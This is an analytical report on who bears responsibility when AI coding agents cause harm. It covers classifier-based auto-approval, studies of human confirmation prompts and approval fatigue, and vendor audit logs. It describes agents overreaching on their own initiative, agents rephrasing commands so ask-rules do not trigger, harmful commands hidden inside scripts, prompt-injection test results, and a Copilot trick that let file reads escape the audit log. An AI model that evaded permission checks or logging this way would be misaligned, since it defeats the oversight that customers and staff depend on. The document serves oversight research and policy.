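If the classifier wrongly approves the deletion of the order database, the retailer's managers and the vendor cannot blame an employee for failing to read a prompt, because no employee clicked a button. In this respect, auto mode takes a person out of the moral crumple zone. The vendor also takes on part of the task of preventing harm.

A vendor does not automatically bear the loss when its model, rather than a person, approves an agent's action. None of the contract clauses that make customers responsible for agents' actions distinguishes between the two kinds of approval. OpenAI also requires customers to provide oversight suited to the task. A retailer that relied on auto-review could argue that it had done so, but OpenAI describes the feature in its documentation as an addition to other safeguards and warns that it can make mistakes. Those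 warnings would also make it hard for the retailer to argue that, when auto-review misjudged a command, OpenAI broke its promise that the product would match its documentation.

Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, but people can do it only if they know such a change is coming, and auto mode doesn't show most actions in advance. An ask rule can restore the prompt for chosen commands, but it matches how a command is written, so the agent may avoid it by phrasing the same operation differently. Anthropic suggests that customers who need a firmer control use a custom check of the full command.

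Experienced customers already add such protections. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who block the most dangerous deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode for work on live systems because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose to feature these technical teams, and a small retailer may have nobody who can do the same work.

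The cause of a wrong approval should matter more than it does under the contracts. By default, the classifier treats a server as live if its name contains "prod" or "production". If the retailer's live server is called "orders-main" and nobody has listed it as sensitive, the classifier may not apply its special protections against remote access. The retailer has a weak complaint in that case, because it could have listed the server in a minute and the vendor could not have guessed that the server was live.

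Other mistakes come from the classifier's judgement. In most of the dangerous approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The retailer could reduce that risk with clearer instructions or a refusal rule. But if its programmer asked only to delete old test orders, and the classifier treated that as permission to delete the whole database, Anthropic's own rules were meant to prevent that error. Anthropic is the better party to bear the loss because only it can correct the classifier for all its customers. Under the standard terms, however, most of the loss would fall on the retailer.

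## Whether people rely on confirmation prompts as they should

The retailer's switch to auto mode removed a useful safeguard only if its programmer would have noticed that the command deleted live orders. Automation researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's action when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. A fair test of a confirmation prompt has to count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, because a programmer who approves everything lets the deletion through and one who refuses everything gets no work out of the agent.

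### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence comes from a coding study by Anthropic, itself a vendor. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

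The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, known as approval fatigue, explains only part of the testers' low refusal rate, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

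Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The counts for the other two combinations can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person check the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. People and the classifier seem to have found the same commands hard to judge.

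The 13.6% is not a reliable measure of how people behave at work. Anthropic paid for the study and wanted to change its default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and somebody guarding an employer's order database might read more carefully. A command inserted from outside probably had little to do with the tester's task, which would help a classifier that compares actions with requests. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not say how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in the study.

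Developers at work would still have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve actions without checking them. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else will approve 99.99% of them. Users who approve 97% are refusing 300 in every 10,000, presumably mostly because the action was unhelpful or not what they wanted. Measuring whether people catch bad actions requires knowing which actions were bad, so the experiment is better evidence than the usage data.

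The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have something readable to judge. But the difference between 39% and 3% does not measure carelessness, because a plan is also a draft and many of those rejections are probably requests for changes.

Users' settings are better evidence that people want the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

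Confirmation prompts cannot help these users, however attentive they are. Auto mode suspends their broadest rules while it is on, so part of its practical benefit comes from restoring a check they had removed.

### Ordinary users and the rule "ask me first"

Programmers are unusual users, and the retailer's service employee is not a programmer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, travelling to an airport and finishing trip plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served its assigned tasks. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked, such as trying to buy a $25 lounge pass or read the user's private messages.

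Yan compared three permission designs that all used the same plain-language descriptions of the actions. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

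| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all of its proper tasks.

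The rules were weak because people mostly put off deciding until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When it did ask, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and they approved 32 of the 46 requests.

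It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more than people who had not. The strictest participants chose "never", so they dropped out of the count of prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But the people who had written rules also blocked less overreach in total, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had dealt with the risk. That would fit Green's warning that oversight gives people a false sense of security, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

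In the automated review group, Yan's reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this weakness because it normally blocks a flagged action without asking the user.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Most participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach, but many travellers would welcome it. Excluding these calls, the group that approved each action blocked 67.6% of the overreach. The study was also a simulation, with no real money or messages at risk. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the pattern was much the same among those assigned at random.

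An "ask" rule can look like a cautious policy while leaving the whole decision to whoever answers the prompt. If the retailer's managers set refunds to "ask", they have not prevented any refunds themselves, but they can still say that they had a policy and that the service employee approved the refund.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of bad actions when they reviewed every one. Anthropic's testers stopped 14%, although they were doing technical work and the commands were clearly dangerous.

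A browser game helps to explain the difference. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reported 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants, approving each action | Wauters's players |
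|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One in a session | 7 of 18 | About one in three |
| What people read | The agent's command | A plain description of the action | The command and the agent's recent history |
| What people thought they were doing | A coding study | Supervising an assistant | Hunting for threats |
| Bad requests stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% | About two thirds |

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50. Shorter sessions would not have brought the testers' refusal rate close to 60%, however, because they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early on.

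The share of bad requests probably matters more. Refusing a doubtful request is a reasonable guess when a third of all requests are bad, but people who have seen only harmless requests can reasonably guess that the next one is safe, and they have little reason to read it. Wauters's players also blocked so many safe commands that developers who did the same at work would soon stop using the agent. The players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and only 20.8% of them caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

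The kind of harm differs too. Anyone can see what is at stake in a request to "read your private messages", while the danger in a shell command may be invisible. Wauters's players missed only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands. But when a command with a familiar name ran a script that sent data to an outside server, they approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game showed the script's contents just above the prompt. This difference cannot explain much of Anthropic's result, however, because the danger in its commands was supposed to be obvious.

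Finally, the participants had different jobs. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were coding, and the prompts interrupted their work. Having the decision as their main task may protect people more than technical knowledge does. None of the three studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so any ranking of the factors is partly guesswork.

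The working conditions of the retailer's service employee fall between those of the two experiments. A refund request is as easy to read as Yan's descriptions, but the employee sees 200 a day, few of them wrong, and answers the phone in between. The earlier example assumed that the employee would catch five of 20 wrong refunds, or 25%. Much higher and lower rates are also plausible, because no study here tested office staff on long runs of mostly correct requests.

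### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys give some idea of how people handle prompts in real jobs, though they cannot measure how many dangerous actions people miss. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline.

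In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for requests they did not expect. If those answers are accurate, staff at work may be more likely to catch a blatant deletion than Anthropic's testers were. But people tend to overstate their own diligence, and they can believe they read prompts carefully if no one has tested them with a bad one.

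Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, too small a difference to mean much. A manager therefore cannot assume that a programmer who is meticulous about code also reads permission prompts.

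Developers who knew about the risks tended to review actions less carefully. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action with less scrutiny than other developers. These are correlations in a volunteer sample, but they give customers little reason to expect a training course on agent risks to fix the problem.

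Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in code were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, changes to live systems, and access to secrets or personal data. Careful people may simply do both, but a concrete change also gives a reviewer something to check.

Vendors should have expected this from earlier research on security warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a field study of 25.4 million browser warnings, found that Chrome users clicked past 70.2% of the warnings about insecure connections. Salerno and colleagues cite other studies that found that repeated exposure dulls people's attention to security warnings, and that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them.

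### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Some describe actual harm, such as a wiped drive, and others describe weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The researchers often found several causes in one case. The model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, the software around it in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105.

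In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent run without asking for confirmation. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In these reports, then, human review usually failed because nobody reviewed the action, and users misread a prompt much less often. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

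The study cannot show how often prompts work, because people report disasters but rarely report the bad commands they refused. It does help in judging who is at fault. A user who approved an uninformative prompt had little chance to prevent the harm. A vendor can fairly point out that users who switched the prompts off gave up their chance to prevent it, but Zhong and colleagues say these users did so because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed, and the design of the prompts is at least part of the cause.

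### How often automated review is wrong

The case for replacing people with a classifier depends on how often the classifier errs, and the 89% catch rate is only one estimate. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far on its own initiative. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

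Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful, but the warning still matters for a customer that knows its staff are careful.

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

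Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. In Codex's auto-review mode, 5.83% succeeded, although OpenAI has since updated that feature. Anthropic's result is mostly due to the underlying models, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models without a reviewer. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

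Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is useful because the actions could affect real files. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

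*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a miss rate far above the 17% that Anthropic had reported. The test covered 253 actions and used requests whose purpose was clear but whose target or scope was not, such as "Clear out the old test orders." The researchers chose ambiguous requests on purpose and tested an early version, so the result shows a weakness of auto mode, not its average performance. The retailer's deletion involved the same kind of ambiguity.

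A command can also be harmful in a way that neither a classifier nor a person can detect by reading it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but deletes the source code in a project where somebody has altered a configuration file. They tested six existing safety systems on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool like this, and the harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the system. Auto mode was one of the six, but they ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so the range does not measure the product that Anthropic sells.

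Their own system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, inspects what changed, and undoes the changes if they go beyond the user's request. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the hidden cases, and only 1.0% of the matching harmless cases were blocked. This is a remedy for the vendor to provide, because even a careful reading of a prompt that shows only a script's name would not tell the retailer's programmer what the script contains.

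A classifier also makes the same errors at every customer that uses it, so an attacker who finds a command that gets through at one company can try it at the next. People's errors don't repeat in this way, since a tired programmer may approve a deletion that a colleague would have refused.

### A year of prompts at one company

This example uses invented figures. A company has 50 developers who each answer 200 prompts a day, 250 days a year, and one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous. The developers would answer 2.5 million prompts a year, of which 250 would be for dangerous actions.

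| Who reviews | Catch rate used | Dangerous actions missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 13.6%, the testers' average | 216 |
| Developers who tire each day | 17% for the first 50 prompts, then 5% | 230 |
| Automated review | 89%, from the August experiment | 27 or 28 |
| Automated review | 83%, from the 52 real cases | About 43 |
| Automated review, then a developer | 89.6% | 26 |

Having developers check every action after the classifier would catch one or two more dangerous actions a year. At five seconds a prompt, this would take them almost 3,500 hours. Automated review also blocks some useful actions. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 2.5 million actions a year, it would block 10,000, or about four a week for each developer. Most of these would cause only a short delay, since the agent usually finds another way.

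The calculation assumes that the company's dangerous actions are as blatant as those in the experiment and that its developers pay no more attention than the testers did. It treats every decision as separate, although a developer who has just lost a database will surely read the next few prompts. It also ignores backups, sandboxes and access limits, which would prevent damage from many of the missed actions. If the rate of dangerous actions were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, every figure in the last column would fall by nine tenths, but developers would still miss about eight times as many dangerous actions as the classifier.

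The comparison depends far more on how well people review commands at work. Developers who caught 80% would miss 50 a year, close to the number automated review would miss at its less favourable rate. Both might do badly on commands with hidden effects.

The two arrangements also differ in who approved the harmful actions that went ahead. The company's developers would have approved 216 of them under manual prompts, while the vendor's model would have approved 27 or 28 under automated review. A customer could satisfy the "human-in-the-loop" wording in Amazon's payment terms by having staff approve 200 actions a day, but on these figures they would stop about one harmful action in seven, and the rest would go ahead with staff approval on record.

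### When a prompt is worth having

Yan's participants refused a majority of the overreaching actions when they reviewed every action, so asking people has some use. They had a short list of clearly described actions and nothing else to do. Vendors can bring their products closer to those conditions. Wang and colleagues propose asking only about high-risk actions and letting routine ones through, so that a prompt again signals real risk. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and in its simulations more frequent questions help only up to a point. This result still needs testing on real people, as Turan acknowledges.

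Prompts need to be more informative as well as less frequent, because Anthropic's testers did poorly even at the start of their sessions. The retailer's programmer, for example, could be told that the command would delete 40,000 live orders and that no backup exists. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend telling users whether they can undo an action. Yan suggests that when somebody chooses "ask", the product should show examples of the questions that will follow. It could then offer narrower rules based on the person's answers, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading too much into those answers, because a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

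Customers can also test whether their own prompts work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, while the design of agents makes the job harder. They suggest, among other things, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The retailer could slip 20 wrong refunds into a week's thousand requests, with the payments disabled. If the employee caught 18, the managers could reasonably rely on the prompt. If the employee caught only three, they would know that the employee's approvals proved very little and that they needed a lower refund limit or a better screen.

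Customers can run this test only if the vendor builds a way to insert harmless fake requests into the platform. A small retailer that plants 20 errors learns roughly how one employee did in one week. The vendor could also run the test across thousands of customers and publish the catch rate for each prompt design. Anthropic learned enough from 1,053 testers to change its default.

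## What audit features record and who can use the record

Confirmation prompts and classifiers work before any damage happens. Afterward, the retailer has to rely on its audit log to learn the cause. Suppose again that the programmer typed "clear out the old test orders" and the agent deleted the live ones. To reconstruct the failure, the retailer needs seven pieces of information.

| What the log should hold | In this case | What it helps to settle |
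|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Clear out the old test orders" | Whether the programmer asked for too much |
| Model version | The model in use that day | Whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour |
| Data read | The database description that the agent misread | Whether the retailer's own labels were misleading |
| Tool call | The exact deletion command | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission | An allow rule, the classifier or a person | Which safeguard let the command through, and who set it |
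| Approver | The programmer or nobody, and what the screen showed | Whether anyone had a fair chance to stop it |
| Effect | 40,000 live orders gone | The size of the loss and what to restore |

An agent platform usually cannot supply the last row by itself. Its log may include the deletion command and a report of success, but the retailer will probably have to check the database log to see how many orders were deleted. The retailer therefore needs both logs, recorded with synchronized clocks.

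Omissions from the log can change who seems to be at fault. If the log omits what the agent read, the deletion looks like a mistake by the vendor's model, even if the retailer had stored live orders in a table called "orders_old". If the log omits the permission, nobody can tell whether the command was approved by Anthropic's classifier or by a rule the programmer wrote a week earlier.

### What four vendors record

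If a customer has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically logs each interaction with its Copilot assistants and with agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. An entry can include the user, the agent and its version, the model and its version, and every file the agent read, created or changed. It can also record that a policy blocked access to a file, or that a file seemed to contain a prompt injection.

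The entry identifies each message by a number but omits its text. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft did this deliberately, and investigators must retrieve the text through eDiscovery, a separate tool for legal searches. Microsoft's list of common fields also lacks a field for a person's approval of an action, so a retailer might need another record to show who approved a change.

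Microsoft keeps these Copilot entries for 180 days. Customers may expect longer, because the premium version of its audit service keeps many other records for a year. judeper's *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot controls, warns financial firms that the one-year rule excludes Copilot entries unless a policy includes them. Customers need another paid licence before they can use Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents across an organisation. The licence terms in Microsoft's *Agent 365* leave customers to judge whether moving data between Microsoft's products meets their compliance needs.

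Amazon leaves much more for the customer to switch on. Its activity log, CloudTrail, keeps 90 days of "management events", such as a change to an agent's connections, at no charge. The agent's own activity mostly counts as "data events", which CloudTrail does not record by default. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* tells customers to select these events if they want a log of each call to an agent. Customers must also turn on logging for requests that pass through AgentCore Gateway, the component that connects agents to tools.

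Prompts and responses go into a different log, which is also off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. A retailer that built its refund agent on Amazon's platform and kept these defaults could look up who had changed the agent's connections last month, but not which refunds the agent had requested, unless its own software or payment system had recorded them.

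Logging the missing entries would cost the retailer very little. AWS charges $0.10 to deliver 100,000 data events. If each of the retailer's 200 daily refunds produced ten events, a year's record would cost 73 cents, plus storage. A platform with billions of events would pay more, but for a small retailer the obstacle is not knowing that the setting exists. CISA's case for safe defaults therefore applies to logs at least as well as to login settings.

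OpenAI offers a detailed log to customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans. According to Elastic, a monitoring company whose software collects these logs, they include prompts, responses and tool calls from Codex, as well as the runs and connector calls of agents that customers build in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the log as append-only, meaning nobody can edit an entry, but keeps it for only 30 days. Customers who want a longer record must keep downloading it.

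That log covers the company's workspace. OpenAI makes its own staff sign in to Codex through its workspace, partly so that the log includes their activity. If one of the retailer's programmers used a personal subscription, the company might have no central record of that work. Codex can also send a stream of events, including decisions about tools, to a system the customer runs. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026) explains that administrators can require this on every developer's machine, and that the stream leaves out the text of prompts unless someone chooses to include it.

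Of Anthropic's audit features, the one called "audit logs" is the least useful for investigating an agent. It is available only on the Enterprise plan, where owners can export the past 180 days. The logs record events such as sign-ins, invitations and the creation or deletion of a chat, but they contain no conversation text, and the list of events includes no tool calls.

The full record comes from the Compliance API, which lets other software collect data. On the Enterprise plan, it returns prompts, responses and the content of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, but only the organisation's "Primary Owner" can turn it on. Developers who build their own agents on the Claude Platform get administrative events but no prompts or responses. Their log starts only when someone enables it and includes no earlier events, according to Anthropic's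 *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026).

| Vendor | Basic record | What the customer must switch on, fetch or buy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | User, agent, model version and files touched | Message text, through eDiscovery; logs of other companies' AI apps, for a fee | 180 days, unless the customer sets a longer period |
| Amazon | Changes to the set-up, and performance figures | Agent and tool requests; prompts and responses | 90 days for changes to the set-up; the customer stores the rest |
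| OpenAI | Prompts, responses and tool calls | An Enterprise or Edu plan; an export for longer storage | 30 days |
| Anthropic, Enterprise plan | Sign-ins, account changes, and chats created or deleted | The Compliance API, for prompts, responses and tool calls | 180 days for audit logs; 30 days for Cowork sessions |

These periods are short compared with the time a dispute can take to arise. If a shopper complains about a wrong refund after six weeks, OpenAI or Anthropic may already have deleted its copy of the session. A lawsuit can begin years later, and by then a retailer that relied on default retention could also have lost the records it needs to claim Amazon's copyright indemnity.

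Vendors also keep some records for themselves. When Claude uses a web browser in Cowork, automated safety checks can process the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. OpenAI holds internal audit and security logs that customers cannot delete through its interface. If the retailer suspected that hidden instructions on a web page had misled its agent, Anthropic might have a screenshot of the page while the retailer had only the page's URL.

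### Gaps in the logs

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without creating the expected log entry. Korman then found that a user could cause this on purpose by asking for a summary of a file and telling Copilot not to link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without the log showing the access.

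Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is Korman's own account, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also described the gap and reported the fix. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman that it would not issue a public vulnerability notice, because it would install the fix itself and customers had nothing to do. On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Customers did not need to update the software, but they did need to know that their old logs might be incomplete. A company that had cleared an employee in June because the log showed no access to a file would have had good reason to reopen the case. Only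 Microsoft was in a position to warn every customer in that situation.

Korman found the fault by accident, while trying to trigger log entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing. Ordinary customers have little reason to compare Copilot's answers with the log, so they would be unlikely to notice a missing entry.

Anthropic disclosed a larger gap more openly. As of March 2026, it stated in its help pages that activity in Cowork did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. It told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork "for regulated workloads". A bank that read this warning could wait before enabling Cowork. The warning also left the customer with the consequences if an administrator enabled Cowork without reading it.

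Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code for Enterprise customers. The announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company that buys Claude through one of those cloud services therefore has to assemble its own record.

Anthropic's cheaper Team plan includes neither audit logs nor the Compliance API. Owners can stream Cowork events to their own monitoring system, but Anthropic cautions that the stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, the conversation history stays there. If managers at a small firm blame that employee for something the agent did, the best record of it may be on the employee's machine.

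Amazon's log of prompts and responses records calls made through one of Bedrock's web addresses but currently does not record calls made through another, called "bedrock-mantle". A developer could switch an agent to the second address for technical reasons and stop logging its calls without realising it.

### Finding the faulty step

Someone still has to interpret a complete log. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked which agent had caused each failure and at which step, and the researchers then asked language models to identify both. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

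Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what a customer could achieve now, but the difference between the two tasks still matters. Anyone can find the step in the retailer's log that deleted the orders. The decisive error came earlier, when the agent read the database description and mistook live orders for test orders. Every later step would have made sense if they had been test orders.

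The step an investigator treats as decisive affects who seems responsible. An investigator who picks the deletion will ask why the programmer or the classifier allowed it, while one who picks the misreading will ask whether the model misread clear labels or the retailer's labels were confusing. Both questions are often fair, since Zhong and colleagues found that many reported cases of file damage had several causes.

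Anthropic's stream of Cowork events makes this work easier by attaching the same identifier to everything that follows from one user prompt, so an investigator can pull out a single chain of actions. A retailer with a full record could also rerun the task on copies of the database, several times with the confusing table's original name and several times with the table renamed. If the agent deleted the live orders in most of the runs with the original name and in none of the others, the name probably contributed. The retailer would need the exact instruction, the data and the same model version, and the vendor decides how long that version stays available.

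### Evidence for and against the customer

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that the log gives customers power. If a vendor broke a promise to show a confirmation prompt before every deletion, the log could prove it. Without the log, the retailer has only the programmer's memory as evidence. A log can also reveal a pattern, such as 20 wrong refunds that all involve orders with two delivery addresses, in time to prevent more.

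Critics can point to the same log as proof that the customer could have noticed the error. Suppose the agent overwrites 2,000 addresses at nine on Monday morning and the parcels leave on Tuesday. The evidence is in the log for a whole day, so a lawyer for a shopper or the vendor will ask why nobody looked. Switching the log off would not help the retailer much, because the lawyer could then ask why it had declined a record that cost less than a dollar a year.

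Vendors also advise customers to monitor their agents. Microsoft says an agent that operates a browser or desktop can increase security and privacy risks, and recommends that customers apply its controls and monitor how people use the agent. This is sound advice, but monitoring takes time. The retailer's agent would produce 800 log entries a day, at four per refund. Reading them at five seconds each would take 67 minutes, and a tired reader would probably miss as much as a tired approver does.

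An automatic alert could prevent some of the harm that a log only records. If the system warned a manager whenever an agent changed more than 50 addresses in an hour, the retailer could stop the parcels on Monday. Dozens of security companies sell products that analyse data from Anthropic's Compliance API. These suit a bank with a security department, but a few basic alerts from the vendor, on by default, would help the small retailer more than another product it has to buy.

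A partial record is the worst kind for an employee. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, once an administrator has set up the Cowork event stream, the default settings in current versions include the user's email address, the name of each tool and whether the user approved the action. They leave out the text of the request and the details of the tool call. If the deletion had happened in Cowork, the retailer's managers could see that the programmer approved something at 14:02, but not the command.

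This default is sensible because prompts and tool calls can contain passwords, customers' details and private messages, and a central log of them would be valuable to a thief. For the same reason, Daniel Vaughan advises leaving prompt text out of Codex's stream unless the security team has approved including it. But Anthropic lets customers capture the details of tool calls separately from prompts. A retailer could therefore record the commands that change its data without storing everything its staff type, as long as it protected the log.

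According to Anthropic's description, the stream records whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it started automatically under existing permissions. The entry for an automatic approval might therefore not show whether a rule written by the retailer or a decision by Anthropic's classifier allowed the deletion. The first would suggest that the retailer is responsible and the second that Anthropic is, so a vendor that wants its log to be fair should record which one applied.

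Only owners can export Anthropic's audit logs, and an employee accused of a careless approval would depend on managers to share the record. The shopper whose address the agent overwrote would usually have to make a legal request to see any of it.

### Duties to keep logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk. If the retailer built another agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the logging requirement would normally apply.

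Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and those logs must record who checked the results. A similar rule for agents would require logs to identify the person who approved an action, but not to record what that person saw.

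Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the Act's word for customers that use a system. Each must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The retailer could owe both duties for its hiring agent, because a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

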